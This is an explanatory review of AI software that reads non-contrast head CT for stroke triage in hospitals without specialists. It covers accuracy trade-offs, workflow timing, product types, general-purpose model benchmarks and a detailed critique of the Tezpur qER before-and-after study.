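# AI reading of plain head CT for stroke triage by non-specialist clinicians: time to treatment and diagnostic safety

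## Stroke, the plain head CT and the decisions it governs

A stroke is a sudden loss of brain function when a clot cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain, or when a vessel bursts and bleeds into it. The two need opposite treatments, but doctors cannot reliably tell them apart by examining the patient, so nearly everyone with a suspected stroke first gets a CT scan. Many hospitals that receive these patients have a scanner but no neurologist or radiologist on site. Companies now sell software that reads the scan and alerts the doctor on duty to bleeding, dead brain tissue or a suspected blocked artery. The usefulness of these alerts depends on what the scan can show and which decisions have to wait for it.

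### Two kinds of stroke

In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery and the tissue beyond it starts to die, forming an infarct. A haemorrhagic stroke is an intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. Ischaemic strokes account for more than 80% of strokes in the United States and more than 60% worldwide, according to the American Heart Association's current guideline, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, 2026). Bleeding may therefore cause almost 40% of strokes worldwide, about twice the US share.

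Doctors can reopen a blocked artery in two ways. Thrombolysis uses an intravenous drug, alteplase or tenecteplase, to dissolve the clot, and small hospitals can provide it. Thrombectomy removes the clot through a catheter, and only specialised centres perform it. Intracranial haemorrhage rules out thrombolysis because the drug can enlarge the bleed and kill the patient.

Even a milder treatment may help one kind of stroke and harm the other. Prabhakaran describes a trial in which ambulance crews lowered the blood pressure of some patients with suspected stroke before they had a scan. Of the trial's 2,404 patients, 50% turned out to have ischaemia and 43% bleeding; the rest had another condition or an uncertain diagnosis. Overall, early treatment made no difference to disability at 90 days, but patients with bleeding did better with it and those with ischaemia did worse. The comparison by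 stroke type was exploratory and so is weak evidence, but it illustrates the danger of treating a stroke before knowing its type.

### What a plain CT shows well and badly

A plain head CT is a CT scan of the head without injected contrast dye; research papers call it non-contrast CT, or NCCT. It shows the density of tissue in shades of grey. Fresh blood is denser than brain and looks white, so a sizeable new haemorrhage is fairly easy to see. An infarct looks darker than the surrounding tissue only once it has taken up water, so in the first hours the change is faint or absent. A clot in an artery sometimes appears as a short bright line but often does not appear at all. A hospital needs CT angiography, a second scan with injected dye, to see the arteries properly.

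A normal plain CT therefore does not exclude an ischaemic stroke. Prabhakaran explains that in many patients the doctor diagnoses it from the symptoms and a scan that is either normal or shows early ischaemic change. MRI is more sensitive to early infarcts, but CT is more efficient and more widely usable. Two of the trials behind thrombolysis, NINDS and ECASS III, used plain CT as their only brain imaging, so Prabhakaran considers it sufficient for most thrombolysis decisions. Its main use in those decisions is to exclude bleeding.

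The plain CT also gives a rough measure of damage. The Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score (ASPECTS) starts at 10 for a normal scan, and the reader subtracts a point for each of ten brain regions that looks damaged. The score helps clinicians decide who can benefit from thrombectomy.

### The decisions in order

Clinicians first need to know whether there is bleeding in the brain. Prabhakaran recommends a brain scan at first evaluation, before any treatment to reopen an artery, and advises hospitals to organise care so that the scan happens as fast as possible, for example within 25 minutes of arrival. If the scan shows blood, the patient leaves the thrombolysis pathway and may need a neurosurgeon, which can mean a transfer if the hospital is small.

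If the CT shows no blood, the doctor decides whether to give thrombolysis. The standard window is 4.5 hours from the start of symptoms or, if nobody saw them start, from when the patient was last known to be well. Within that window, the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) calls for rapid treatment of disabling symptoms without advanced imaging. Symptoms are disabling if they would prevent the patient from managing basic daily activities or returning to work if they persisted. Being unable to walk counts as disabling even if the patient has a low score on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), the usual bedside measure of severity. For mild, non-disabling symptoms, two antiplatelet drugs are a better choice than thrombolysis.

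The doctor also measures blood glucose, because very low or very high glucose can cause symptoms like those of a stroke. Treatment need not wait for clotting tests unless there is reason to expect an abnormal result. Mild or moderate early ischaemic change on the scan does not rule out treatment. Tissue takes hours to darken, so a clearly dark area may mean the stroke began earlier than reported, and the doctor should ask again when the symptoms started.

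Prabhakaran puts the risk of bleeding at about 0.5% when a doctor gives thrombolysis to someone whose symptoms turn out to have another cause, such as migraine or a seizure. Giving the drug to someone with an overlooked haemorrhage is far more dangerous, so software that helps with this decision has to be judged first on the bleeds it misses.

Next comes the possibility of a large vessel occlusion, a clot in one of the brain's main arteries. Thrombectomy is among the most effective treatments in medicine: in the best results, doctors need to treat only three patients for one more to benefit. At most 10% to 15% of patients with acute stroke are eligible, however, and selecting them normally takes CT angiography. The main windows in Prabhakaran's guideline are these:

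| Treatment | Time since onset or last known well | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Thrombolysis | Up to 4.5 hours | Disabling symptoms; no bleeding on plain CT |
| Thrombolysis | 4.5 to 9 hours, or waking with symptoms within 9 hours of the midpoint of sleep | Perfusion imaging (a map of blood flow) shows tissue that treatment could save |
| Thrombolysis | 4.5 to 24 hours | Large vessel occlusion with tissue to save; no access to thrombectomy; expert direction |
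| Thrombectomy, front circulation | Up to 6 hours | NIHSS 6 or more; ASPECTS 3 to 10 |
| Thrombectomy, front circulation | 6 to 24 hours | NIHSS 6 or more; ASPECTS 6 to 10, or 3 to 5 in selected patients under 80 |
| Thrombectomy, basilar artery | Up to 24 hours | NIHSS 10 or more; only mild damage on the scan |

The thrombectomy rows apply to patients with little or no disability before the stroke. The later thrombolysis windows require perfusion imaging, and a further option for strokes of unknown onset requires MRI, so a hospital with only plain CT can offer neither. The TWIST trial tried to select patients who woke with a stroke using plain CT alone. Its result tended to favour treatment, but Prabhakaran judges that the trial was probably too small to be conclusive.

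The last decision is whether to transfer the patient. Someone eligible for both treatments should get thrombolysis at once, and staff should arrange thrombectomy without waiting to see whether the thrombolysis works. RACECAT, a randomised trial in rural Catalonia, compared going straight to a distant thrombectomy centre with stopping first at the local hospital in 1,401 patients with a suspected large vessel occlusion. It found no difference in disability at 90 days. Patients who proved to have a haemorrhage did worse after the longer journey. The local hospitals in the trial were unusually quick, so the result supports stopping at a good small hospital but provides little evidence about slow ones. Where local hospitals are slow and transfers poorly organised, Prabhakaran allows that direct transport may be reasonable.

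### Who decides at a hospital without specialists

In rural hospitals, an emergency doctor or general physician usually makes these decisions. At Tezpur, in north-east India, physicians without neurological training lead the stroke unit. Such non-specialist clinicians can get outside help in several ways.

Teleradiology, in which a radiologist at another site reads the scan, is the most direct substitute for an on-site expert. Prabhakaran recommends it for emergency departments that cannot interpret brain imaging themselves. Most of the evidence comes from telestroke, in which a neurologist sees the patient by video link and looks at the scan. In the pooled STRokE DOC trials, neurologists reading scans remotely agreed with a blinded expert committee in 95.4% of cases about whether the scan ruled out thrombolysis. In a separate observational study, fewer than 2% of remote neurologists' readings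 differed from neuroradiologists' readings in a way that mattered clinically.

Video consultation also led to more accurate decisions about thrombolysis than telephone consultation, although doctors gave the drug about equally often in both groups. A telephone call to a stroke specialist is still a reasonable fallback where neither video nor local expertise is available, but the doctor at the bedside must then describe the patient and, if the specialist cannot open the images, the scan as well.

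All of these arrangements need a specialist who is free at the right moment. Software would save little time at a hospital that already gets a remote reading in ten minutes, but it could save much more at one that waits an hour or has no specialist to ask.

### Measuring time

Studies of stroke care measure different intervals in a patient's care, so their results are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman's right arm and speech fail at 13:10. She reaches a rural hospital at 14:20 and has a plain CT at 14:42. A radiologist in another city reports at 15:12 that there is no bleeding. The doctor confirms that she is eligible for tenecteplase, talks to her family, and injects the drug at 15:24. CT angiography at 15:40 shows a large vessel occlusion. She leaves by ambulance at 16:30 and arrives at 17:30 at the thrombectomy centre, where the catheter enters her artery at 18:00.

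Now suppose the doctor had a trustworthy reading 5 minutes after the scan instead of 30, and acted on it.

| Measure | From | To | Her time (minutes) | With the faster reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-CT time | Arrival | Plain CT | 22 | 22 |
| CT reading time | Plain CT | Usable reading | 30 | 5 |
| Time to intervention | Plain CT | First treatment that depended on it | 42 | 17 |
| Door-to-needle time | Arrival | Thrombolysis | 64 | 39 |
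| Onset-to-needle time | First symptoms | Thrombolysis | 134 | 109 |
| Door-in-door-out time | Arrival at first hospital | Departure for the centre | 130 | 105 to 130 |
| Door-to-puncture time | Arrival at the centre | Catheter enters artery | 30 | 30 |

The software shortens only the wait for the reading. It doesn't change the 70 minutes before she reached hospital or the 12 minutes of checks and conversation before the injection. She leaves earlier only if an ambulance is free earlier; if the district's only ambulance is out until 16:30, she leaves at 16:30 regardless. If the doctor waits for the radiologist's report anyway, the software saves no time.

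The same 25-minute saving cuts time to intervention by 60%, door-to-needle time by 39% and onset-to-needle time by 19%. A study that measures from the scan will report the largest percentage, even though the brain has been without blood since the first symptoms.

The American Heart Association's *Time Target Update* (2019) allows 25 minutes from arrival to the start of the scan, 45 to its interpretation and 60 to thrombolysis. A stricter set of targets, for hospitals that aim to begin clot removal within 90 minutes, allows 20, 35 and 45 minutes for the same steps. Both sets leave 15 to 20 minutes between the start of the scan and its interpretation, so a hospital that keeps to this interval cannot save more than that by reading faster.

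Transfer times have more room for improvement. The recommended door-in-door-out time is 120 minutes or less. In an American registry of 108,913 transferred patients that Prabhakaran cites, the median was 174 minutes, and only 27.3% of patients left within the target. The median for patients eligible for thrombectomy was 132 minutes, compared with 78 minutes at the local hospitals in the Catalan trial.

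Prabhakaran reports that each 15 minutes of earlier thrombolysis was associated with 4% lower odds of dying in hospital and 4% higher odds of walking independently at discharge. At that rate, treatment 25 minutes earlier would raise the invented patient's odds of doing so by about 7%. The gain is modest, and the estimate may be off because patients treated sooner can differ in other ways. In a pooled analysis of five trials, thrombectomy left 39% of patients less disabled when doctors expected to start it at 3 hours and 30% at 6 hours. At 8 hours the figure was 16%, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

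### Measuring accuracy

A faster reading helps only if it is right. To measure accuracy, researchers compare the software's output with a reference standard, the reading or test that they treat as the truth. For bleeding this is usually an expert's reading of the same scan, and for a blocked artery it is usually CT angiography. Suppose that software examines 1,000 plain CTs, of which 100 show intracranial haemorrhage:

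| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of scans with bleeding that the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of scans without bleeding that it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The doctor on duty, who sees only the software's answer, needs two other figures. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 90 of 135, or 67%. The negative predictive value is the share of "no finding" results that are correct, here 855 of 865, or 98.8%.

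Predictive values depend on how common bleeding is among the patients scanned. Suppose a stroke unit uses the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, and 400 of every 1,000 scans show bleeding, close to the 43% in the ambulance trial. The software misses 40 haemorrhages and correctly clears 570 scans, so the negative predictive value falls to 93.4%. About one cleared patient in 15 is in fact bleeding, compared with one in 87 at the first hospital. A patient whose bleed is missed could receive a clot-dissolving drug if the doctor relied on the software alone.

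## How the software gets from scan to alert

A scan passes through several computers on its way from the scanner to the doctor's phone, and any of them can delay or lose the result. The hospital at Tezpur used qER, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai. *Artificial Intelligence-based automated CT brain interpretation to accelerate treatment for acute stroke* (Chiramal, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the route the hospital's scans took.

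### From the scanner to the phone

The scanner outputs a head CT as files in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The files often include several versions of the same scan, called series, with thicker or thinner slices or with settings that bring out bone or soft tissue. At Tezpur, the hospital's IT technician installed qER on the computer attached to the scanner. At first a radiographer had to upload each scan to the cloud by hand, but from June 2022 the computer sent every scan automatically as soon as imaging ended.

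The software then has to find a series it can use. *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings* (Chilamkurthy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version of qER, which used a plain series of horizontal slices with soft-tissue settings. It resampled the series to slices about 5 mm thick and shrank each slice to 224 by 224 pixels. It also prepared three versions of every slice, each covering a different range of densities: one for brain, one for bone and one that separates the skull from blood lying against it. The bone version also helps detect bleeding, because a fracture makes a bleed beneath it more likely.

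The software gives each possible finding a score between 0 and 1 and treats it as present if the score is above a set threshold. At Tezpur, an app then alerted the physicians on their phones. They could open a report of the findings, the key slices with the suspected abnormalities marked, and the scan itself. The remote radiologists could not see the software's report, so their reading was an independent check.

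Singapore General Hospital uses a program called iScreen that looks only for bleeding. *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans* (Yap, 2026) reports that when iScreen flags a scan, a text message goes to both the neuroradiologist and the treating doctor, and the neuroradiologist reads that scan ahead of the others in the queue. Flagged scans are labelled "ICH positive" and the rest are left unlabelled, so an unlabelled scan may be one that iScreen cleared or one that it never processed. The hospital has about 100 radiologists who can find out which, but a doctor working alone would need an explicit "no finding" result.

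iScreen takes about six minutes, while the median at Tezpur was 16, mostly because of a slow internet connection. The computing itself can be quicker still. Temmen, Becks and colleagues (2023), in *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow*, timed a platform from the scanner maker Canon at a Dutch university hospital and found that it took 65 seconds on average to check a plain CT for bleeding. Radiologists there took 69 seconds, although on a different group of patients.

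### Training the model

The 2018 version of qER used neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable settings. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers and changes the settings slightly to reduce the errors. Chilamkurthy and colleagues collected 313,318 head CTs, with their radiology reports, from centres in India. They set aside the scans of 23,163 patients for testing and used the rest for development.

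A report may record a bleed without identifying every slice that shows it, so annotators labelled each of the 165,809 slices in 4,304 scans with the types of bleeding visible in it. In 1,706 images they also marked the exact pixels that showed blood, to train a second network to outline bleeds. The main network scored one slice at a time, and another program combined those scores into a score for the whole scan.

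Chilamkurthy and colleagues did not separate old bleeding from new in their labels, which limited what the algorithms could tell apart. Old blood darkens on CT until it resembles an infarct or fluid, and the algorithms occasionally flagged infarcts and wide fluid spaces as haemorrhage. They also performed less well on small bleeds and on bleeds near the base of the skull.

Labelling scans by hand is slow, and newer models need less of it. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) describes FM-HCT, a model first trained on 361,663 plain CTs without manual labels. For part of this training, the model had to fill in hidden pieces of a scan. It processes the whole three-dimensional scan instead of separate slices. When its developers then trained it to detect particular diseases from small labelled sets, it did better than models trained from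 scratch.

### Turning a score into yes or no

Chilamkurthy and colleagues reported results at two thresholds for 21,095 test scans, of which 2,494 showed bleeding according to the radiologists' reports. At the lower threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% and specificity 73.0%; at the higher one, they were 83.5% and 90.0%. Those rates correspond to roughly these numbers of scans:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
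|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 2,246 | 2,082 |
| Bleeds missed | 248 | 412 |
| False alarms | 5,032 | 1,853 |
| Scans correctly left unflagged | 13,569 | 16,748 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 31% | 53% |

Raising the threshold avoids about 3,180 false alarms but misses 164 more bleeds, or one more for every 19 false alarms avoided. That may be a reasonable trade-off in a department where a radiologist soon reads every scan, because the alert changes only the order of reading. It is a poor one for a doctor about to give thrombolysis based on a "no finding" result. However, the lower threshold flags about a third of all scans, and most of those alerts are wrong. Each false alarm could delay thrombolysis for a patient who should have it.

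These counts describe the 2018 algorithms, and later versions of qER perform differently. The trade-off applies to any product that turns a score into a yes-or-no result, so a buyer should ask which threshold the manufacturer chose and for what use. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of bleeding only if the developer has calibrated the scores against real outcomes.

### What the products look for

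Stroke software is a crowded market. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Diagnosis and Management of Stroke* (2023) lists 22 products with US approval from 18 companies, including a few for rehabilitation. The imaging products differ in what they look for and, more importantly for a small hospital, in the scan they need. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (2026) divides the main tasks by type of scan in much the same way as this table:

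| Output | Scan needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intracranial haemorrhage | Plain CT | qER, CINA ICH, Rapid NCCT Stroke, iScreen |
| Infarct | Plain CT | qER |
| Mass effect and midline shift | Plain CT | qER |
| Early-damage score (ASPECTS) | Plain CT | e-ASPECTS |
| Suspected large vessel occlusion | Plain CT | Rapid NCCT Stroke, Methinks |
| Large vessel occlusion | CT angiography | Viz LVO, CINA LVO |
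| Map of blood flow | CT perfusion | Brainomix 360 Stroke, Canon's platform |

Mass effect is pressure on the brain from blood or swelling. It can cause midline shift, the sideways displacement of the brain's centre line. Both indicate how severe the injury is, whatever its cause. An infarct alert needs more careful interpretation, because the software may be marking an old stroke unrelated to the current symptoms.

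Products for finding blocked arteries on CT angiography cover only some arteries. In *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software*, Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues (2022) tested Viz LVO on blockages of the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. CINA LVO, which Canon includes in its platform, also covers the near part of the second segment. Neither tests for clots in the basilar artery at the back of the brain, although thrombectomy can treat clots there too.

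A hospital without CT angiography can use only the products that work on the plain scan. *Performance of RAPID noncontrast CT stroke platform* (2023) evaluates one that looks for both bleeding and signs of a large vessel occlusion. Sanders, Keigher and colleagues (2025), in *Methinks AI software for identifying large vessel occlusion in non-contrast head CT*, studied another that estimates whether an artery is blocked. A plain CT often doesn't show the clot, so a negative result does little to rule out a blockage, and a positive one is a reason to arrange angiography or call a thrombectomy centre.

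### Late and missing results

At Tezpur, late results were far more common than missing ones. Scans sometimes waited for hours during the months when uploading depended on the one radiographer on duty. Chiramal and colleagues left those months out of their comparison of treatment times, so their main result applies only to automatic upload. Over the two study periods after installation, six months in total, only 2 of 990 scans had no report from the software.

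Large files can also slow the transfer. Temmen and colleagues sent perfusion scans to Canon's platform in 0.5 mm slices, and they suggest that 1 mm slices and a more efficient version of DICOM would shorten transfer and processing. A hospital with a weak connection could first check which series it sends, because a stroke program that needs only one plain series doesn't use the others.

Some scans do not include the series the software needs. When Chilamkurthy and colleagues assembled a second test set, 32 of the 725 scans they selected contained no plain series of horizontal slices. They also excluded patients with signs of earlier brain surgery and children under seven. The software may still return a result for such patients, but there is no evidence from this study that the result is reliable.

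Patient movement is harder to catch because a blurred scan can still arrive on time and in the right format. In the University of Cincinnati's *How artificial intelligence is offering new hope for stroke patients in Alaska* (2026), the neurologist Joseph Broderick cites movement and badly performed scans as reasons for a doctor to review the images too. The preparation steps that Chilamkurthy and colleagues describe don't include a check for blur. A doctor who sees streaks or doubled edges on the marked slices should therefore distrust the result, whether positive or negative, and consider repeating the scan.

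### General-purpose models and newer head-CT models

A hospital without stroke software might consider a general-purpose multimodal model, a chatbot that accepts images as well as text. The published results are discouraging, though they lag behind the technology. *Where Are We Now?* (Wu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 400 single CT slices, half of them showing bleeding. GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash were right 59% to 62% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. A medical student scored 68.5% but missed more than half the bleeds. Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 84.5% of the bleeds but wrongly flagged 60% of the slices without bleeding. Single slices are also an unfair test of what a model could do with a full scan.

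Later models do better at some parts of the task. In *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), a test that included GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models differed little in recognising basic facts about a scan. Diagnosis was much harder, and identifying the exact subtype of disease was hardest. File format can also be an obstacle. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2026) notes that the absolute volume of a bleed could not be derived from the JPEG images given to GPT-5 because they contained no physical scale.

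Models trained on hospital scans have a clear advantage over general-purpose models. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly 1 million CT and MRI studies from the University of Michigan's health system. Users can discuss a scan with it, and it can write a report on the scan. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemma 4 in 16 of 17 comparisons, and its average lead over GPT-5.4 was 15.9 percentage points.

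Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of false assumptions in the user's question. On 320 normal studies, GPT-5.4 avoided reporting a serious abnormality 87.7% of the time when the question was neutral, but only 51.4% of the time when the question falsely stated that there was one and gave its location. Neuro-VL stayed above 95% throughout. This weakness matters in stroke care because the doctor nearly always has a diagnosis in mind and may well type it into the question.

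Zhao and colleagues tested Neuro-VL on stored scans, not on patients awaiting treatment. Newer general-purpose models have come out since these studies, so the scores do not show how well current models would do. Until someone tests the current models on full scans from stroke patients, a hospital has no measured miss rate to consider when deciding whether to use them.

### Which hospitals have the software

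In the United States, large specialised hospitals have adopted stroke software fastest. Casey Pelzl and colleagues at the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute examined Medicare bills for 2,116 hospital stays between October 2020 and December 2023 in which patients needed thrombolysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hospital resources tied to AI adoption for stroke detection*. They looked for a temporary extra payment that Medicare offered for software that detects large vessel occlusions. Comprehensive stroke centres, which offer the most advanced treatment, and hospitals with 1,000 or more beds billed for it most often. The patient's age, sex, race and stroke severity made no significant difference.

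*Hospital resources, not patient factors, drive stroke AI adoption* (Iversen, 2026) reports that hospitals billed for the software in 14.8% of the stays overall and in 21% at the peak in 2022. Hospitals serving poorer communities were less likely to bill for it. The drop in 2023 may reflect billing more than use, because the payment had begun to phase out. The data also leave out software that hospitals used without claiming the payment, and provide little information on programs that detect only bleeding.

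Pelzl and colleagues suggest shared or centralised services for hospitals that cannot set up the software, and some networks already buy it for all their members. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (2026) describes how the Swedish region of Västra Götaland introduced Brainomix 360 Stroke in every hospital at once in June 2022. Imaging Technology News' *OSF Healthcare, RapidAI Expand Enterprise AI Partnership* (2026) reports that a health system in Illinois and Michigan is extending RapidAI's platform from a few sites to all 18 of its hospitals. In Alaska, which has only five specialists who can perform thrombectomy, a network of clinicians uses AI to analyse scans while patients are on their way to hospital.

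A small hospital outside such a network can also run the software. At the 130-bed hospital in Tezpur, the hospital's own technician installed qER in February 2021 with guidance from the manufacturer's engineers. Scans did not upload automatically until almost a year and a half later, partly because pandemic travel restrictions delayed technical work.

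## Time to treatment in a hospital without specialists: the Tezpur study

The hospital at Tezpur provides the most direct evidence on whether this software gets patients treated sooner when no specialist is on site. Chiramal and colleagues compared stroke patients there before and after the hospital began using qER and found that the median time from scan to treatment fell from 80 minutes to 58.5. The software may account for only part of this drop, because the hospital's remote radiologists also became faster between the two periods and the first period was during the pandemic. Few patients in either period received thrombolysis, the most time-sensitive treatment.

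### The hospital and its stroke unit

Baptist Christian Hospital is a charity hospital in Assam, where high blood pressure is common and bleeding causes an unusually large share of strokes. Its emergency room has ten beds. Each eight-hour shift has one junior medical officer, one consultant physician, three nurses and two support staff.

The 2024 paper grew out of its first author's master's thesis, *Can Artificial Intelligence based Automated CT Brain Interpretation Software help Early Clinical Decision Making* (Chiramal, 2023), which contains details that the paper leaves out. According to the thesis, radiologists in Bangalore, about 3,000 km away, report the hospital's CT scans. Neurologists in Ludhiana advise on thrombolysis. *Time is Brain* (Antony, Webster and colleagues, 2021) describes doctors sending these neurologists the images over WhatsApp. The nearest comprehensive stroke centre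 is in Guwahati, 180 km away.

The hospital's doctors and nurses already had training in stroke care. The hospital set up a six-bed stroke unit in 2016, and stroke experts taught its physician over Skype in two-hour sessions, three times a week for a month. The physician then taught the nurses and therapists. *Implementation of a Physician-Based Stroke Unit in a Remote Hospital* (John, William and colleagues, 2021) compares 125 patients admitted before the unit opened with 125 admitted after. Complications fell from 45% to 28%, and the average stay fell from five days to four.

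Recovery did not clearly improve. One month after the stroke, 36% of surviving patients in the earlier group and 40% in the later group had a good functional outcome, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths in hospital fell from 11 to 4, but total deaths by one month rose from 13 to 19, and neither change was statistically significant. Reorganising stroke care as a whole produced no measurable difference in recovery among 250 patients, so a smaller study of faster scan readings had little chance of detecting one. The training also limits how far the results apply, since doctors with no stroke protocol might respond differently to the same alert.

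### What the software added to the doctors' routine

Before the hospital had qER, the doctor on duty read the scan and checked that reading against the remote radiologist's report when it came. When unsure about a critically ill patient, the doctor phoned the radiologist to ask for an early report. The doctor also consulted the neurologists in Ludhiana about patients who might receive thrombolysis.

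All of this continued after the hospital installed the software, but the doctors now also had the phone alert and the AI report. Chiramal explains that under qER's instructions, the software is an additional triage tool, and the physician must still interpret the scan, relate it to the patient's condition and contact a radiologist when in doubt. When a doctor's reading differed from the software's, the doctor asked a radiologist to settle it, either the remote radiologist or a junior one who had joined the hospital by late 2022.

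The new radiologist slightly complicates the comparison. Chiramal and colleagues note that he mainly handled other imaging, such as ultrasound, and had no part in routine or emergency CT reporting. Still, doctors in the later period could sometimes ask him about a puzzling scan, while those in the earlier period had no radiologist on site to ask.

An alert could save time by getting a busy doctor to look at the scan sooner, or by making the doctor confident enough to treat before the radiologist reports. In Antony and colleagues, Jemin Webster, a physician at the hospital and a co-author of the study, emphasises the first benefit, saying that doctors in a crowded casualty room learn of a critical scan without having to open the workstation. He also says that qER makes doctors more confident in their judgement. The study has no data on when doctors opened the alerts or whether they acted on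 them, so it cannot separate these two effects.

### Treatment times before and after

The study covers three periods of three months:

| Period | Adults scanned | Software |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 323 | None |
| January to March 2022 | 330 | qER, manual upload |
| September to November 2022 | 660 | qER, automatic upload |

The hospital installed version 2 of qER in February 2021, but Chiramal and colleagues chose later months, when uploading was more stable. The results therefore describe the software when it was working fairly well, after a long and difficult installation. The comparison of treatment times uses only the first and last periods.

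The Tezpur study includes patients with acute stroke who received a treatment that depended on the scan. The treatment for ischaemic stroke was thrombolysis or an antiplatelet drug such as aspirin or clopidogrel. The treatment for bleeding, or for pressure on the brain from any stroke, was mannitol, which reduces pressure inside the skull. There were 72 such patients before the software was introduced and 102 after.

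| Time from scan to treatment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 80 minutes | 58.5 minutes |
| Range for the middle half of patients | 57 to 140 minutes | 30 to 118 minutes |
| Mean | 130 minutes | 123 minutes |
| Within 30 minutes | 3 patients (4.2%) | 26 patients (25.5%) |
| Within 60 minutes | 19 patients (26.4%) | 53 patients (52.0%) |
| More than 180 minutes | 10 patients (13.9%) | 17 patients (16.7%) |

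The median fell by 21.5 minutes, or 27%. The estimated typical reduction was 21 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 38, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the interval is wide, and a 7-minute reduction would be a minor improvement.

Chiramal and colleagues then used quantile regression to estimate how the median and quartiles of time to treatment differed after the software arrived, adjusting for age, sex and type of treatment. The median was 22 minutes lower, and the 25th percentile, which marks the fastest quarter of patients, was 26 minutes lower. The 75th percentile, which marks the slowest quarter, was 14 minutes lower, but its standard error was 24 minutes, so the estimate is compatible with no change or an increase.

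The improvement was therefore concentrated among patients who were already getting treatment fairly quickly. The mean hardly changed because a few very long waits dominate it, and those persisted. In the thesis, which analysed almost the same patients, 19 people in the later period waited more than three hours for treatment, but only four radiology reports took that long, so at least 15 of the 19 must have been waiting for something other than the scan report.

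Patients also spent longer in the emergency room. The median time from the scan until they left for a ward, another hospital or home rose from 136 minutes to 156. Chiramal and colleagues suggest that bed availability and referrals delayed patients, which is plausible because a faster reading does not free a bed. The study provides very little evidence on whether AI speeds up transfers for thrombectomy, because only two of the 174 patients were recorded as referred elsewhere.

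The median wait for the software's report was 16 minutes, about 12 for the upload and 4 for the analysis. In the thesis, 6 of the 91 reports with a recorded time took more than an hour. The median treatment in the later period still came more than 40 minutes after the median AI report, so a better internet connection would have removed only a small part of the remaining wait.

### How much of the change was due to the software?

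Chiramal and colleagues call their study an interrupted time series. In a full interrupted time series, researchers measure an outcome at many points before and after a change, for example every month for a year on each side, so they can see whether treatment times were already falling and whether the change made them fall faster. The Tezpur comparison has only one three-month block on each side, with 19 months between them, so it cannot show whether times were already falling.

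*Reporting of fairness and equity in regulator-cleared commercial AI for acute stroke*, a systematic review from a research group at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, provisionally rates the study at serious risk of bias because the manufacturer funded it and there may have been a trend over time. This brief assessment is not wholly reliable, since it wrongly lists the study among those that did not report diagnostic accuracy.

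The pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation. The baseline months fell in its first year, when COVID-19 patients were overwhelming the hospital. By the later period, the hospital was scanning twice as many adults. Chiramal and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the periods could distort the comparison, but they say the emergency room had the same number of staff on every shift throughout. They also take the longer stays there as a sign that its services had not expanded.

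These replies make a general improvement inside the emergency room less likely. If anything, twice as many scans for the same staff should have lengthened the wait. They do not deal with an improvement in Bangalore, which the thesis documents but the paper does not mention. In the thesis, Chiramal compared 73 patients before with 103 after and also measured how long the remote radiologists took to report:

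| Minutes from the scan | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report, 25th percentile | 58 | 34 | 24 |
| Radiologist's report, median | 69 | 47 | 22 |
| Radiologist's report, 75th percentile | 104 | 75 | 29 |
| Treatment, 25th percentile | 57 | 30.5 | 26.5 |
| Treatment, median | 83 | 59 | 24 |
| Treatment, 75th percentile | 144 | 128 | 16 |

The radiologists had no access to the software's results, and Chiramal did not expect their reporting times to change. She attributes the faster reporting to a lighter workload and the return of teleradiology staff as the pandemic eased. Treatment times fell by about as much as report times. The median treatment came 14 minutes after the median report in the earlier period and 12 minutes after in the later one. The results would have looked much the same if the doctors had ignored the software and waited for the radiologist.

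The baseline may also have been unusually slow. Antony and colleagues wrote in April 2021 that the hospital's radiology reports took 15 to 60 minutes. In the baseline months, none of the 73 reports arrived within 30 minutes and 49 took more than an hour. By late 2022, most reports were within the 15-to-60-minute range.

The software could still account for some of the 22 minutes by speeding up the radiologists indirectly. Antony and colleagues also say that the alerts help doctors draw the remote radiologists' attention to critical scans, and a doctor who has just received an alert may phone Bangalore to ask for an urgent report. No figures show how often this happened.

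The fastest treatments provide better evidence that the software helped. In the thesis, 26 patients in the later period were treated within 30 minutes of the scan, but only 13 radiology reports arrived that quickly. So at least 13 patients were treated before the radiologist's report, compared with three in the earlier period. Four of the 26 were treated in less than five minutes, and no AI report with a recorded time arrived that fast. The doctors of at least nine patients therefore acted without the radiologist's report but possibly with the software's. In the earlier period, two patients were treated between 5 and 30 minutes after the scan, both before any report.

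The timing fits as well. In the later period, 16 patients received treatment 20 to 30 minutes after the scan, just after most AI reports would have arrived, compared with one in the earlier period. But some of those 16 may have had an early radiology report, and the numbers are small.

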